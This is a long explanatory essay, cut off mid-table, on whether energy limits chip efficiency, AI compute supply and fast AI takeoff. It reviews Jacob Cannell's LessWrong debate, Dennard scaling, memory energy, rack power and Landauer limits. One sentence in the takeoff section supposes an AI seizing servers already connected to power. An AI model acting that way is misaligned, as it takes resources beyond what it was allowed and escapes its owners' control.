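# Energy as a limit on chip progress, the cost of AI compute and fast AI takeoff

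## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence runs on chips that turn electricity into calculation and heat. AI developers have gained more compute, the amount of calculation they can use, because each generation of chips does more work than the last and because companies buy more chips. Energy could slow both improvements in chips and growth in their number. A chip that gets too hot cannot run at full speed, and a data center without enough power cannot run all its chips. Electricity also adds to the cost of every calculation, although buyers have so far spent much more on chips.

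Energy limits matter for AI risk because some researchers expect AI to improve itself very quickly once it roughly matches human ability. If that improvement requires far more compute, and the compute requires more power than anyone can supply, the power shortage would slow the improvement.

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument from biology. Cannell estimated that the human brain, which runs on about 10 watts, comes close to the best that physics allows for a conventional computer with that power budget. If so, hardware will have little room left to improve by the time machines match the brain, and he therefore expected a slower transition. If the brain instead fell short of the physical limit by a factor of a million, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI had caught up with people. That might take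 two decades at the usual pace, but an AI working on its own hardware might do it much faster.

Several readers thought Cannell was measuring the wrong thing. In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, the user Vaniver compared brains to birds, which fly far per calorie but are slower than jets. Vaniver added that the brain evolved when calories were scarce, whereas running a graphics chip at 200 watts now costs almost nothing. Cannell agreed that electricity is cheap but said it still becomes a constraint, and he estimated power and cooling for one brain-sized AI at roughly $2,000 a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, replied that $2,000 is trivial for a machine that can do a person's work. He took the figure as evidence that energy is not a "taut" constraint, meaning one with no slack.

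The claim at issue is Cannell's reply that energy is "a primary constraint on Moore's Law", the long trend toward denser chips, and therefore also a primary limit on a fast takeoff using GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He argued that the world's power supply could not support much more AI compute than that of all human brains combined. He conceded that energy probably doesn't tightly constrain the cost of early human-level AI, but he expected it to make up a larger share of the cost in the longer run, either because chips become cheaper to make or because slower progress lets them hold their value longer.

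Kokotajlo then asked whether Cannell was claiming a taut constraint. The question was fair because the reply had moved from chip design to the world's electricity supply and then to the price of renting a computer. Elsewhere in the thread, Kokotajlo compared energy to cheese, saying that an AI that ate a billion kilograms of cheese a second would be in trouble, but that nobody designs AI around its cheese consumption. Cannell thought the comparison made no sense because computation is a way of organizing energy. Kokotajlo was talking about price and Cannell mostly about physics, so both could be right.

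### Power, energy and compute

Energy is measured in joules, and power is the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second. Utilities bill for energy in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A GPU drawing 300 watts, the figure Cannell used to compare a GPU with the brain, uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours in a day of continuous work.

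A data center's electricity bill depends mainly on the kilowatt-hours it uses, but its grid connection limits how many watts it can draw at once. An operator with plenty of money can therefore still lack the power capacity to run more equipment. Operators state this capacity in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). One gigawatt would run about three million 300-watt GPUs, not counting cooling and other equipment.

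Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Manufacturers first built GPUs (graphics processing units) to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models requires the same kind of calculations, mostly to multiply large tables of numbers. Google's TPU and other specialized AI chips also do these calculations, and people often call all of them "GPUs".

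People use "Moore's Law" loosely for several kinds of progress in chips. Strictly, it is the trend in which the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) on a chip doubled about every two years. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price, measured in FLOP per second per dollar. Energy efficiency is the amount of computation per joule, measured in FLOP per joule, which is the same as FLOP per second per watt.

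One of these measures can improve while the others stay the same. For example, a new chip might have twice the transistors and twice the speed of the old one, but also twice the price and twice the power draw. Moore's Law would have held, but speed per dollar and calculations per joule would not have changed.

Cannell's essay uses "Moore's Law" in all three senses. In a passage on shrinking components, it means transistor density. The opening argument about the brain treats a millionfold gap in energy efficiency as a millionfold "Moore's Law" improvement. In a footnote about Nvidia's revenue, the term means computing speed per dollar. The claim that energy constrains Moore's Law therefore means something different in each case. Physical limits on energy per operation directly limit efficiency. They restrict density only when the extra transistors produce more heat than the chip can shed.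 They affect price-performance even less directly, because a manufacturer could learn to make the same chip for half the money without reducing its energy use.

Kokotajlo suggested that Cannell might have meant that chips would keep getting cheaper in every respect except energy, until energy made up most of the cost. Cannell accepted this as one of two ways energy's share could grow, the other being slower depreciation.

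In the debate about AI risk, "takeoff" means the passage from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, which LessWrong writers also call a hard takeoff or "foom", this takes days, weeks or months. The usual proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster.

### Share of cost and binding limits

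Kokotajlo had another reason to doubt that energy was a taut constraint: as he understood it, energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of compute. He asked how such a small part of the cost could be holding anything back. The answer depends on whether more energy is available to buy.

A company that rents out racks of GPUs might spend $100 to run one rack for an hour, with $5 going on electricity and $95 on chips, building and staff, and charge customers $130. If the price of electricity doubles, the cost rises to $105 and the business carries on much as before. If the price stays the same but the local utility has no more power to supply, the company cannot run another rack, however many customers are waiting and however cheap chips become. Electricity can therefore stop production from growing even when it makes up only 5% of the cost.

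Economists call such a limit a binding constraint because relaxing it now would raise output. They measure how tightly it binds by its shadow price, which is the most a user would pay for one more unit of the scarce input. In the example, enough electricity for one more rack-hour would bring in $130 against $95 of other costs, so the company would pay up to $35 for power with a list price of $5. It would pay even more if it had already bought the chips and they were sitting idle, because the money spent on them would be gone either way.

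Conversely, an input can account for half of a firm's costs without limiting its output, if sellers have plenty of it at the going price.

An electricity shortage does not always raise the price of electricity or its share of costs. Utilities commonly charge regulated rates and make new customers wait for a connection, so a shortage can delay a data center without raising its bill. A low energy share is good evidence that the price of electricity matters little, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the next data center can get electricity.

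Kokotajlo's inference also required that AI companies could buy more power at about the current price, which was a reasonable assumption at the time. The argument resumed in April 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote there that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them. Cannell, on the other side of the argument, largely agreed, calling GPU production "by far the current bottleneck". But if chip factories expand faster than power plants and transmission lines, electricity can become the binding constraint without any change in its share of the cost.

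### Four claims and what would test them

Cannell's short reply contains a physical claim, an accounting claim, a supply claim and a claim about takeoff. They need different evidence, and some could be false even if the others are true.

The physical claim is that energy limits chip progress. It would hold even if electricity were free, because a chip still has to get rid of its heat. Evidence would favor the claim if transistor counts kept rising while efficiency barely improved, or if designers left parts of a chip switched off to keep it cool. Continued large gains in FLOP per joule would count against it, as would a slowdown caused by something else, such as the cost of building new factories, if heat remained manageable. In 2022 Cannell thought GPUs were within a factor of about ten to a hundred of their practical limit, so his version of the claim allows a good deal more progress before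 chips reach that limit.

Testing the accounting claim requires measuring the energy share, which is the cost of electricity divided by the total rental cost of compute. The rental cost covers everything needed to have a chip available and running. Most of the cost other than electricity is depreciation, the chip's loss of market value as it wears out and as better chips appear. Cannell reasons that if better chips arrive more slowly, an old one loses value more slowly, so electricity becomes a larger part of a smaller total. The energy share could therefore rise even if the price of electricity stayed the same.

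Evidence for the prediction would be that used GPUs hold their resale value, owners keep them in service longer, and the energy share rises as a result. It would count against the prediction if the share stayed flat even though chips lasted longer, which could happen if each new generation cost more per watt. If the share rose because electricity became more expensive, that would fit the prediction but not support the reasoning behind it.

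In the supply claim, power limits the total quantity of compute. The maximum computing speed that a power supply can support equals its power, in watts, multiplied by the energy efficiency of the chips, in FLOP per joule. A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore raises that maximum as much as a tenfold larger power supply. The physical claim affects the supply claim because, once chips reach a limit on efficiency, total compute can grow only if new power plants are built.

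Finished chips waiting in warehouses for a grid connection would be strong evidence that power is limiting AI compute, as would companies paying several times the normal rate to get electricity sooner. If power arrives as fast as the chips do, and developers still cannot get all the chips they want, something else is the constraint. Cannell's version of the claim concerned a distant ceiling, the point at which AI compute would rival that of all human brains together. Such a ceiling can exist for years without having any effect, while a shortage of grid connections in one region can limit compute long before the world as a whole runs short of power.

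Cannell's step from energy to takeoff speed drew the most resistance. One commenter under *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that new and better chips take too long to make to contribute to anything that happens within days or months. A fast takeoff would have to come from better code, more or better training, or using more existing hardware, and a slowdown in chip progress would hardly affect any of these. Only using more hardware clearly requires more power, and even then an AI could take over servers that someone else had already connected to power.

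A critic in the 2023 discussion accepted nearly all of Cannell's technical summary but found it insufficient to show that AI would not improve explosively. Cannell replied that neither side could prove its case beyond doubt, but that the physics still weakened the argument for a fast takeoff. He reasoned that evolution had optimized the brain's learning methods while it was making the brain's hardware efficient, which would leave less for an AI to gain through software. This is an indirect reason to expect smaller gains, but it does not limit them. Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired the analysis, restricted the prize to the technical claims and left open whether the conclusions about takeoff followed.

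Whether energy would limit an intelligence explosion depends on how much additional compute the explosion needs, and how soon. If each large step in ability takes many times more computation, a fixed power supply would slow AI researchers down, whether they are human or artificial. But if they can make a system far more capable on the machines it already runs on, the explosion could begin and advance far before anyone had to build a power plant.

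## Why smaller transistors stopped cutting power enough

Chips ran into an energy limit well before the AI boom. For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cut its energy use. In theory, the saving was large enough that a square millimeter of chip needed no more power, however many transistors manufacturers fitted onto it. Around 2005, the saving became too small to offset the added transistors. Transistors kept shrinking, but heat now limited how many could run at once and how fast.

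### Switching power

A digital circuit represents a 1 by charging a short stretch of wire and the transistor inputs connected to it, and a 0 by draining the charge away. Each charge and discharge turns a fixed amount of energy, CV², into heat. C is the capacitance, meaning how much charge the wire and inputs hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage. Charging produces half of the heat and discharging the other half, which is why Bill Dally, chief scientist of the GPU maker NVIDIA, writes the energy of a single switch as ½CV² (Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*). Multiplying CV² by how often it happens gives the switching power of the whole chip:

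P = a C V² f

Here P is the power in watts, C is now the total capacitance of all the circuits, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor, a, is the average fraction of the capacitance that charges and discharges in one cycle.

A chip with a billion small circuits, each with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), draws 200 watts if it runs at 1 volt and 2 billion cycles a second and a tenth of the circuits switch in each cycle. Halving the clock frequency cuts that to 100 watts, but the chip then does half as much work per second, so each calculation uses as much energy as before. Lowering the voltage to 0.7 volts at the original frequency cuts power to 98 watts with no loss of work, provided the transistors can still switch fast enough.

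### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens if designers divide both a transistor's dimensions and its voltage V by a factor k. A transistor's input works like two plates with an insulator between them, and its capacitance C is proportional to the area of the plates divided by the gap. The area falls by a factor of k² and the gap by k, so C falls by k. The smaller transistor also switches k times faster, so the frequency f can rise by k. The power per transistor, CV²f, changes by a factor of (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k². Each square millimeter now holds k² times as many transistors, so its power stays the same.

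Each new generation typically had a k of about 1.4, so a chip got twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast and using half the power.

The industry followed these rules only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in step with transistor size. Power density still rose about thirtyfold, mainly because designers doubled clock frequencies each generation, faster than the transistors improved. Chips were therefore already hot when the voltage stopped falling.

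Smaller transistors stopped cutting power enough because of leakage. A transistor turns on when its input voltage passes a threshold, but it never turns off completely below that threshold. The leakage current grows exponentially as the threshold voltage is lowered. At the temperature of a working chip, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the effect comes from the heat energy of the electrons. Designers could lower only the supply voltage and keep the threshold the same, but the transistor would then switch more slowly because the supply voltage would be closer to the threshold.

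Supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*. By then leakage made up a significant part of total power in fast chips, and Dennard and his coauthors calculated that lowering the supply and threshold voltages again would raise total power for the same performance. The insulator under the transistor's input had also become so thin that current leaked through it. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the limit on its thickness at about seven atoms. Manufacturers got around this limit in 2007 with hafnium-based insulators, but lowering the threshold voltage still increased leakage.

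The table repeats the calculation with the voltage fixed.

| Change when dimensions shrink by k | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Clock frequency | k | k |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 1/k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per square millimeter | k² | k² |
| Power per square millimeter | 1 | k² |

Power density now doubles every generation. Dennard and colleagues projected the same rate, a fourfold rise over two generations, and called it "a severe cooling challenge".

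At fixed voltage, energy per switch still falls by a factor of nearly 6 over five generations, compared with about 180 under Dennard's rules. The actual drop was somewhere in between because voltages kept falling slowly. In 2023, Dally gave about 0.5 volts as the practical figure and said that going lower makes circuits too slow. Switching at 0.5 volts instead of 1.2 cuts the energy by a factor of almost 6.

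Engineers disagree slightly about when Dennard scaling ended. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk by one of the designers of Google's TPU, puts it at about 2004, while the chip-design company Rambus reports a general consensus on 2005 to 2007.

### Parallel chips and dark silicon

The power limit first affected clock speeds, which stopped rising around 2007 at about 3 billion cycles a second. Manufacturers still had more transistors each generation, so they built several processors, or cores, onto one chip.

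Parallel work also saves energy. Horowitz and his coauthors point out that two units running at half speed can replace one at full speed and use less power, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If half speed allows the voltage to drop by a fifth, the pair does the same work for 64% of the power. The saving depends on splitting the work into parts that can run at the same time, and much ordinary software doesn't split well.

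Even at a constant clock frequency, power density rises with each generation. The number of transistors doubles, but the energy per switch falls only to about 71% of its previous value, so running all of them takes about 1.4 times the power. If the power budget stays the same, the chip can keep only 71% of its transistors busy. After four generations, it can run only a quarter of them. Engineers call the rest "dark silicon", although some of it runs slowly or in turns. The 71% matches Rambus's figure of only a 40% gain in energy efficiency per generation for a given chip area.

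When a chip cannot run all its transistors at once, its designers have good reason to get more work out of those that do run. In *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) argued that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would need specialized processors.

General-purpose CPUs wasted a lot of energy that chip designers could save. By Dally's figures, a complete instruction on one ARM processor takes 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but adding two 16-bit integers takes only 0.032 picojoules of that. Nearly all the rest goes to fetching the instruction, working out when to run it and finding its inputs. A GPU spreads that overhead over many calculations. When a single instruction multiplies small blocks of numbers together, the overhead is about 22%. Google's first TPU went further, with a 256-by-256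 grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbors. The chip uses each number it fetches more than a hundred times, which by Jouppi's account cuts the overhead per calculation more than tenfold. AI suits such chips because its calculations are easy to split up.

Specialized hardware and smaller number formats made up for much of the efficiency gain that Dennard scaling no longer provided. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Dally estimated that AI hardware became 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024. He credited mainly the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, and said the gains had not come from smaller transistors. The figure compares different kinds of arithmetic, since a 4-bit calculation is far less precise than a 32-bit one. Even so, useful computation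 per joule kept improving after Dennard scaling ended.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

The same formula explains why memory uses so much energy. A wire's capacitance is proportional to its length, so sending a bit twice as far takes at least twice the energy. Long wires also need amplifiers along the way, which can make the energy rise faster than the distance (Lee and Bruck, 2026, *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*). Dally's rule of thumb is that moving data on a chip takes 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimeter, while an addition takes one femtojoule per bit. An addition therefore uses as much energy as moving its input a hundredth of a millimeter.

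*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collected energy measurements for the A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2020, and used them to predict the energy use of AI workloads to within about 7%. The table converts these figures to 16-bit numbers. L2 is a cache that all the GPU's cores share, and HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of memory chips stacked beside the GPU.

| Operation on an A100 | Energy (picojoules) | Matrix FLOP for the same energy |
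|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in a matrix unit | 0.7 | 1 |
| Read a number from memory inside a core | 25 | 36 |
| Read it from the L2 cache | 75 | 108 |
| Send it over a link to another GPU | 128 | 183 |
| Read it from HBM | 210 | 300 |

Older hardware had a similar gap. Lee and Bruck cite Horowitz's measurements from an earlier generation of chips, in which a floating-point operation used 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules and reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip used 1,300 to 2,600. When the energy for a 32-bit operation had fallen from 3.7 to 1.3 picojoules, a read from ordinary memory still used about 1,300. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic but barely change the distance to the memory chip.

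Estimates of the energy gap between memory on and off the chip vary widely. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at about a hundredfold per byte, but on the A100, accessing HBM takes only about eight times as much energy as accessing memory inside a core. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on which two memories one compares. Dally gives 5 picojoules per word for a small memory next to the arithmetic units, 50 for a larger one elsewhere on the chip and 640 for the low-power DRAM used in phones. HBM uses less energy than ordinary DRAM partly because it sits so close to the processor.

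Experts also disagree about whether data movement accounts for most of the energy AI uses. At the National Academies workshop, Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data uses much more energy than computing, while Dally said that better communication had left computation with most of the demand. The answer depends largely on how often a chip uses each number it fetches. A language model writing for a single user reads each of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. On an A100, the read takes 210 picojoules and the useful arithmetic takes 1.4. If the chip serves 150 users together, it can read the weight once for all of them, and reading and arithmetic then use about the same amount of energy. Training reuses numbers even more, so it fits Dally's description, while serving a single user fits Sze's.

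### Power per chip and per rack

Chip makers have also let their products use more power. NVIDIA's A100 drew 400 watts, and its Rubin, six years later, draws 2,300, according to *英伟达Rubin平台实现100%全液冷* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. Competition evidently contributed to the increase, along with physics. NVIDIA first announced 1,800 watts for Rubin and reportedly raised the figure to stay ahead of a rival AMD chip of about 1,700 watts (*Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Tom's Hardware).

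After his essay, Cannell wrote on LessWrong that GPU power was roughly doubling with each generation. Power per GPU has risen almost sixfold in the three generations from the A100 in 2020 to Rubin, or about 1.8 times per generation, which is close to his figure. Part of the increase comes from a change in what counts as one GPU. The A100 had a single processor die (one piece of silicon), while Rubin has two in one package, so power per die has roughly tripled over the same period.

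The power draw of racks has grown faster than that of chips because manufacturers pack GPUs closer together to keep the connections between them short. A rack of four NVIDIA eight-GPU servers from 2020 drew 26 kilowatts, or 6.5 per server. Racks of the Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin, draw about 120 to 130 kilowatts, according to Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at about 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on its power setting. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, provides for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack.

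NVIDIA planned a 600-kilowatt rack, called Kyber, for the next version of Rubin. The rack has reportedly been delayed to 2028, but *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to a circuit board, not heat. The industry is already preparing for racks of nearly a megawatt, according to *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach 1MW* (Li, 2026).

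Air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space. Google switched to water cooling with its third TPU, and NVIDIA's Rubin systems have no fans. According to the NVIDIA article *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), pumps push a mixture of water and glycol through metal plates on top of the chips. The coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. At that temperature rise, a 230-kilowatt rack needs roughly six liters of coolant a second.

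Warm coolant also saves power. At 45°C, it is hotter than the outside air almost everywhere, so large radiators can remove the heat, and many sites need refrigeration on only a few days a year. Cooling used to take up to 40% of a data center's electricity, so operators who use warm coolant can give more of their supply to the chips.

Operators can also fit in more chips by evening out peaks in power demand. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. The racks are rated for a maximum of about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, so they can't all draw their maximum at the same time. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, reports a 13% cut in peak power during training. NVIDIA expects this and other measures to allow up to 40% more GPUs for the same power capacity.

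Heat has been a more flexible limit than the fixed-voltage calculation suggests, because better cooling let manufacturers raise each chip's power draw. Every rack then needed a larger electricity supply.

### Cannell's successive barriers

In a comment under *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell described the end of Moore's Law as a series of barriers, each of which only a narrower class of designs can pass. The end of Dennard scaling was the barrier that stopped serial processors (CPUs). He expected energy per operation to stop improving next, which would block machines that keep memory and processing apart, including GPUs and TPUs. Only neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain, and chips that calculate inside their memory would get much further. The last barrier is size itself, and only quantum or reversible computers would pass it. A reversible computer avoids erasing information, so the Landauer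 limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, would not apply to it.

Kokotajlo replied that he would not have objected to the essay's line about AI becoming more like the brain if the essay had included this explanation. He still thought they disagreed about takeoff.

Engineers accept the first barrier, though "blocked" is a little strong for CPUs, which kept gaining cores. They also broadly accept that shrinking must end and that moving data takes a lot of energy. *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to Cannell's full picture. It estimates that computers of the time used 100 to 10,000 times as much energy as the thermodynamic limit, so efficiency gains would soon have to slow. But engineers had derived that limit for machines with separate memory and processor, and the paper argues that other designs might go much further.

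The order of the barriers is less certain. Chien (2025), in *Facing Computing's Challenges at the End of Technology Scaling*, dates the end of Moore's Law to 2020. If that is right, transistors stopped shrinking, or nearly did, while GPUs were still becoming more efficient by other means.

Cannell's main conjecture is that GPUs will stall and only brain-like or in-memory designs will keep improving. Lee and Bruck make a similar case, and calculate that putting computation next to its data could cut energy use by a factor of 30 or more. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix, which stands to gain from such a shift. The calculation also assumes that moving data takes a thousand times as much energy as the operation it serves, but the ratio is far lower in chips that reuse their data.

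Tests of real hardware have given mixed results. UPMEM, a company that builds processors into memory chips, reported a twentyfold gain in power efficiency. Independent researchers measured energy savings of 11 to 20% on some database operations and a 58% increase on others. At the National Academies workshop, Tamar Eilam of IBM described a brain-inspired prototype as extremely efficient but able to run only smaller models.

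GPU makers can also shorten the distance between memory and processor without giving up the GPU, by stacking memory directly on top of the processor. Optical links would instead make the distance matter less, because their energy use hardly depends on it. Sze warned that such methods still face problems with manufacturing cost, reliability and cooling. If they work, the resulting chip would be part GPU and part in-memory computer, and it is unclear which side of Cannell's second barrier it would fall on.

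## How much more efficient conventional chips can become

Cannell's second barrier is the point at which GPUs stop becoming more energy-efficient. Estimates of the remaining improvement range from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 3 million. The lowest assumes that GPUs keep their present design and only their transistors shrink. The highest follows almost directly from a law of physics, without considering whether anyone could build the machine.

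### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.

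The heat appears because erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the surroundings must take up the difference as heat. Ordinary arithmetic constantly erases bits. For example, if a circuit adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, it no longer holds the information needed to tell whether the inputs were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5.

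The amount is so small that nobody could measure it for fifty years. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first successful measurement. Physicists used a laser to trap a tiny bead in a double well and tracked it as it flipped from one side to the other.

A working switch needs more energy than this, mainly for reliability. An energy barrier separates a bit's two states, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes the bit over it. The chance is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At 0.1 eV, the chance is about 2%.

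In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell assumed that 1 eV, about 55 times the Landauer limit, was enough for reliable computing, with one error in 10²⁵ switches. That looks slightly too low, because at room temperature the formula gives about one error in 10¹⁷ switches, or around a hundred errors a second in a large GPU. Reaching one error in 10²⁵ takes about 1.5 eV. This factor of 1.5 matters little here, because the other inputs to such estimates are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

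Erasing a bit faster also takes more energy. The energy used comes close to kT ln 2 only if the erasure happens slowly, and a chip's transistors switch about a billion times a second.

### Cannell's estimate

Cannell considered a GPU with about 10 billion transistors, half of them switching a billion times a second. At 1 eV per switch, it would draw roughly 1 watt. He estimated that a real 2021 GPU drew about 100 watts, a hundred times as much. But he also assumed that each minimal transistor would need perhaps ten minimal lengths of wire, which would cut the possible gain from a hundredfold to about tenfold. These two estimates give his range of one to two orders of magnitude. The result depends a good deal on the assumption that half the transistors switch in each cycle. A tenth is more usual, and would make the gap five times as large.

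Cannell treated each wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Passing a bit from one tile to the next takes the minimum energy for a reliable bit. One eV per nanometer is 160 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, which he rounded to 100. He thought that wires running at a tenth of a volt, with elaborate error correction, might get down to 10. Real wires on chips use between 10 and 100, and Dally's rule of thumb is also 100. Cannell took the match as evidence that wires were already near their limit.

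A footnote in Cannell's essay gives a third, much lower figure, drawn from a 2012 paper by Ralph Cavin and colleagues on the last generations of conventional transistors. A GPU built at those limits could have 100 times as many transistors as a 2021 model, or about 3 trillion, but would be only about 3 times as energy efficient. Running all the transistors at full speed would therefore take about 33 times the power (100/3), raising a 300-watt GPU to 10 kilowatts.

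Cannell called 10 kilowatts unrealistic and expected designers to leave much of the chip dark or resort to "crazy cooling designs". NVIDIA's Rubin already draws nearly a quarter of that, so the figure looks less unrealistic than it did in 2022. The threefold gain also covers only the transistors and wires. Designers can exceed it with the same transistors by getting more useful arithmetic out of each switch.

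### The dispute over erasure and wires

The LessWrong post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) disputes both halves of the estimate. It accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that the computer doesn't have to dissipate all that energy. A machine could recover most of it during erasure and lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit. The post also argues that moving a bit has no minimum energy loss. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it could in principle recover the energy that set it moving.

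Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn all of a bit's energy into heat each time they switch. Machines that recover that energy are a different and so far hypothetical technology. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" every time. A critic argued that his case against a fast takeoff needed the stronger claim, but Cannell disagreed because the takeoff he was arguing against starts on ordinary GPUs.

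The concession matters because an engineering limit lasts only until someone finds a way around it, whereas a thermodynamic limit applies to every future inventor, including an AI. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Cannell dismissed superconducting wires as impractical, although superconductors that work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen already exist.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes rejected dividing wires into tiles altogether. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimeter long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. No part of the wire copies a bit from its neighbor, so the energy needed to erase a bit does not apply to each nanometer.

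Byrnes traced the real loss to a mismatch between the voltages that transistors and wires need. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire would stand out clearly from the electrical noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so using a voltage roughly a thousand times higher than necessary takes about a million times more energy than necessary.

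To recover that factor of a million, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or replace the transistor with a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes listed several candidates, including tiny mechanical relays and transistors based on quantum tunneling. He thought the physics was sound for at least some of them but did not particularly expect any to reach commercial chips.

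Byrnes also estimated the losses in wires that keep today's voltage, and got a figure close to Cannell's. This is because a chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimeter, which makes CV² at half a volt 50 femtojoules per millimeter. Cannell's number was about right for the chips people build, even though the tile model is probably the wrong explanation for it.

Another user, spxtr, offered coaxial cable as a counterexample. A signal sent at 5 billion cycles a second through 100 meters of a commercial cable loses about nine-tenths of its power. By standard information theory, the cable could still carry about 160 billion bits a second, losing roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, or 1/200 of Cannell's lowest figure. Cannell replied that calling his bound "fundamental" had been a mistake, and that he meant wires packed as tightly as possible. A coaxial cable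 saves energy by being thick, which makes it too large to connect transistors within a chip.

The contest that began with *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* ended that July. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested the cable test. Under the rules, he rewarded entrants for moving the debate forward and did not judge who was right. The debate turned Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman, from a supporter of Cannell's view into a skeptic. He called the tile model "likely invalid" but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

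The exchange mostly refuted the argument that physics forbids more efficient wires. It weakened the forecast that engineers will struggle to make them much less, since Byrnes largely agreed with that forecast.

### Epoch AI's model

Erdil was also working on an estimate of his own with colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, asked how many operations per joule the best possible conventional chip could perform. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) They split the energy of one operation into a part for transistors and a part for wires:

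E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. They assumed that each switch charges one wire, so N is also the number of wires. C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. They calculated leakage separately and found it small enough to leave out.

| Input | Low | High | Basis for the range |
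|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches, and wires, per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with heavy overhead |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | A tenfold improvement, or none |
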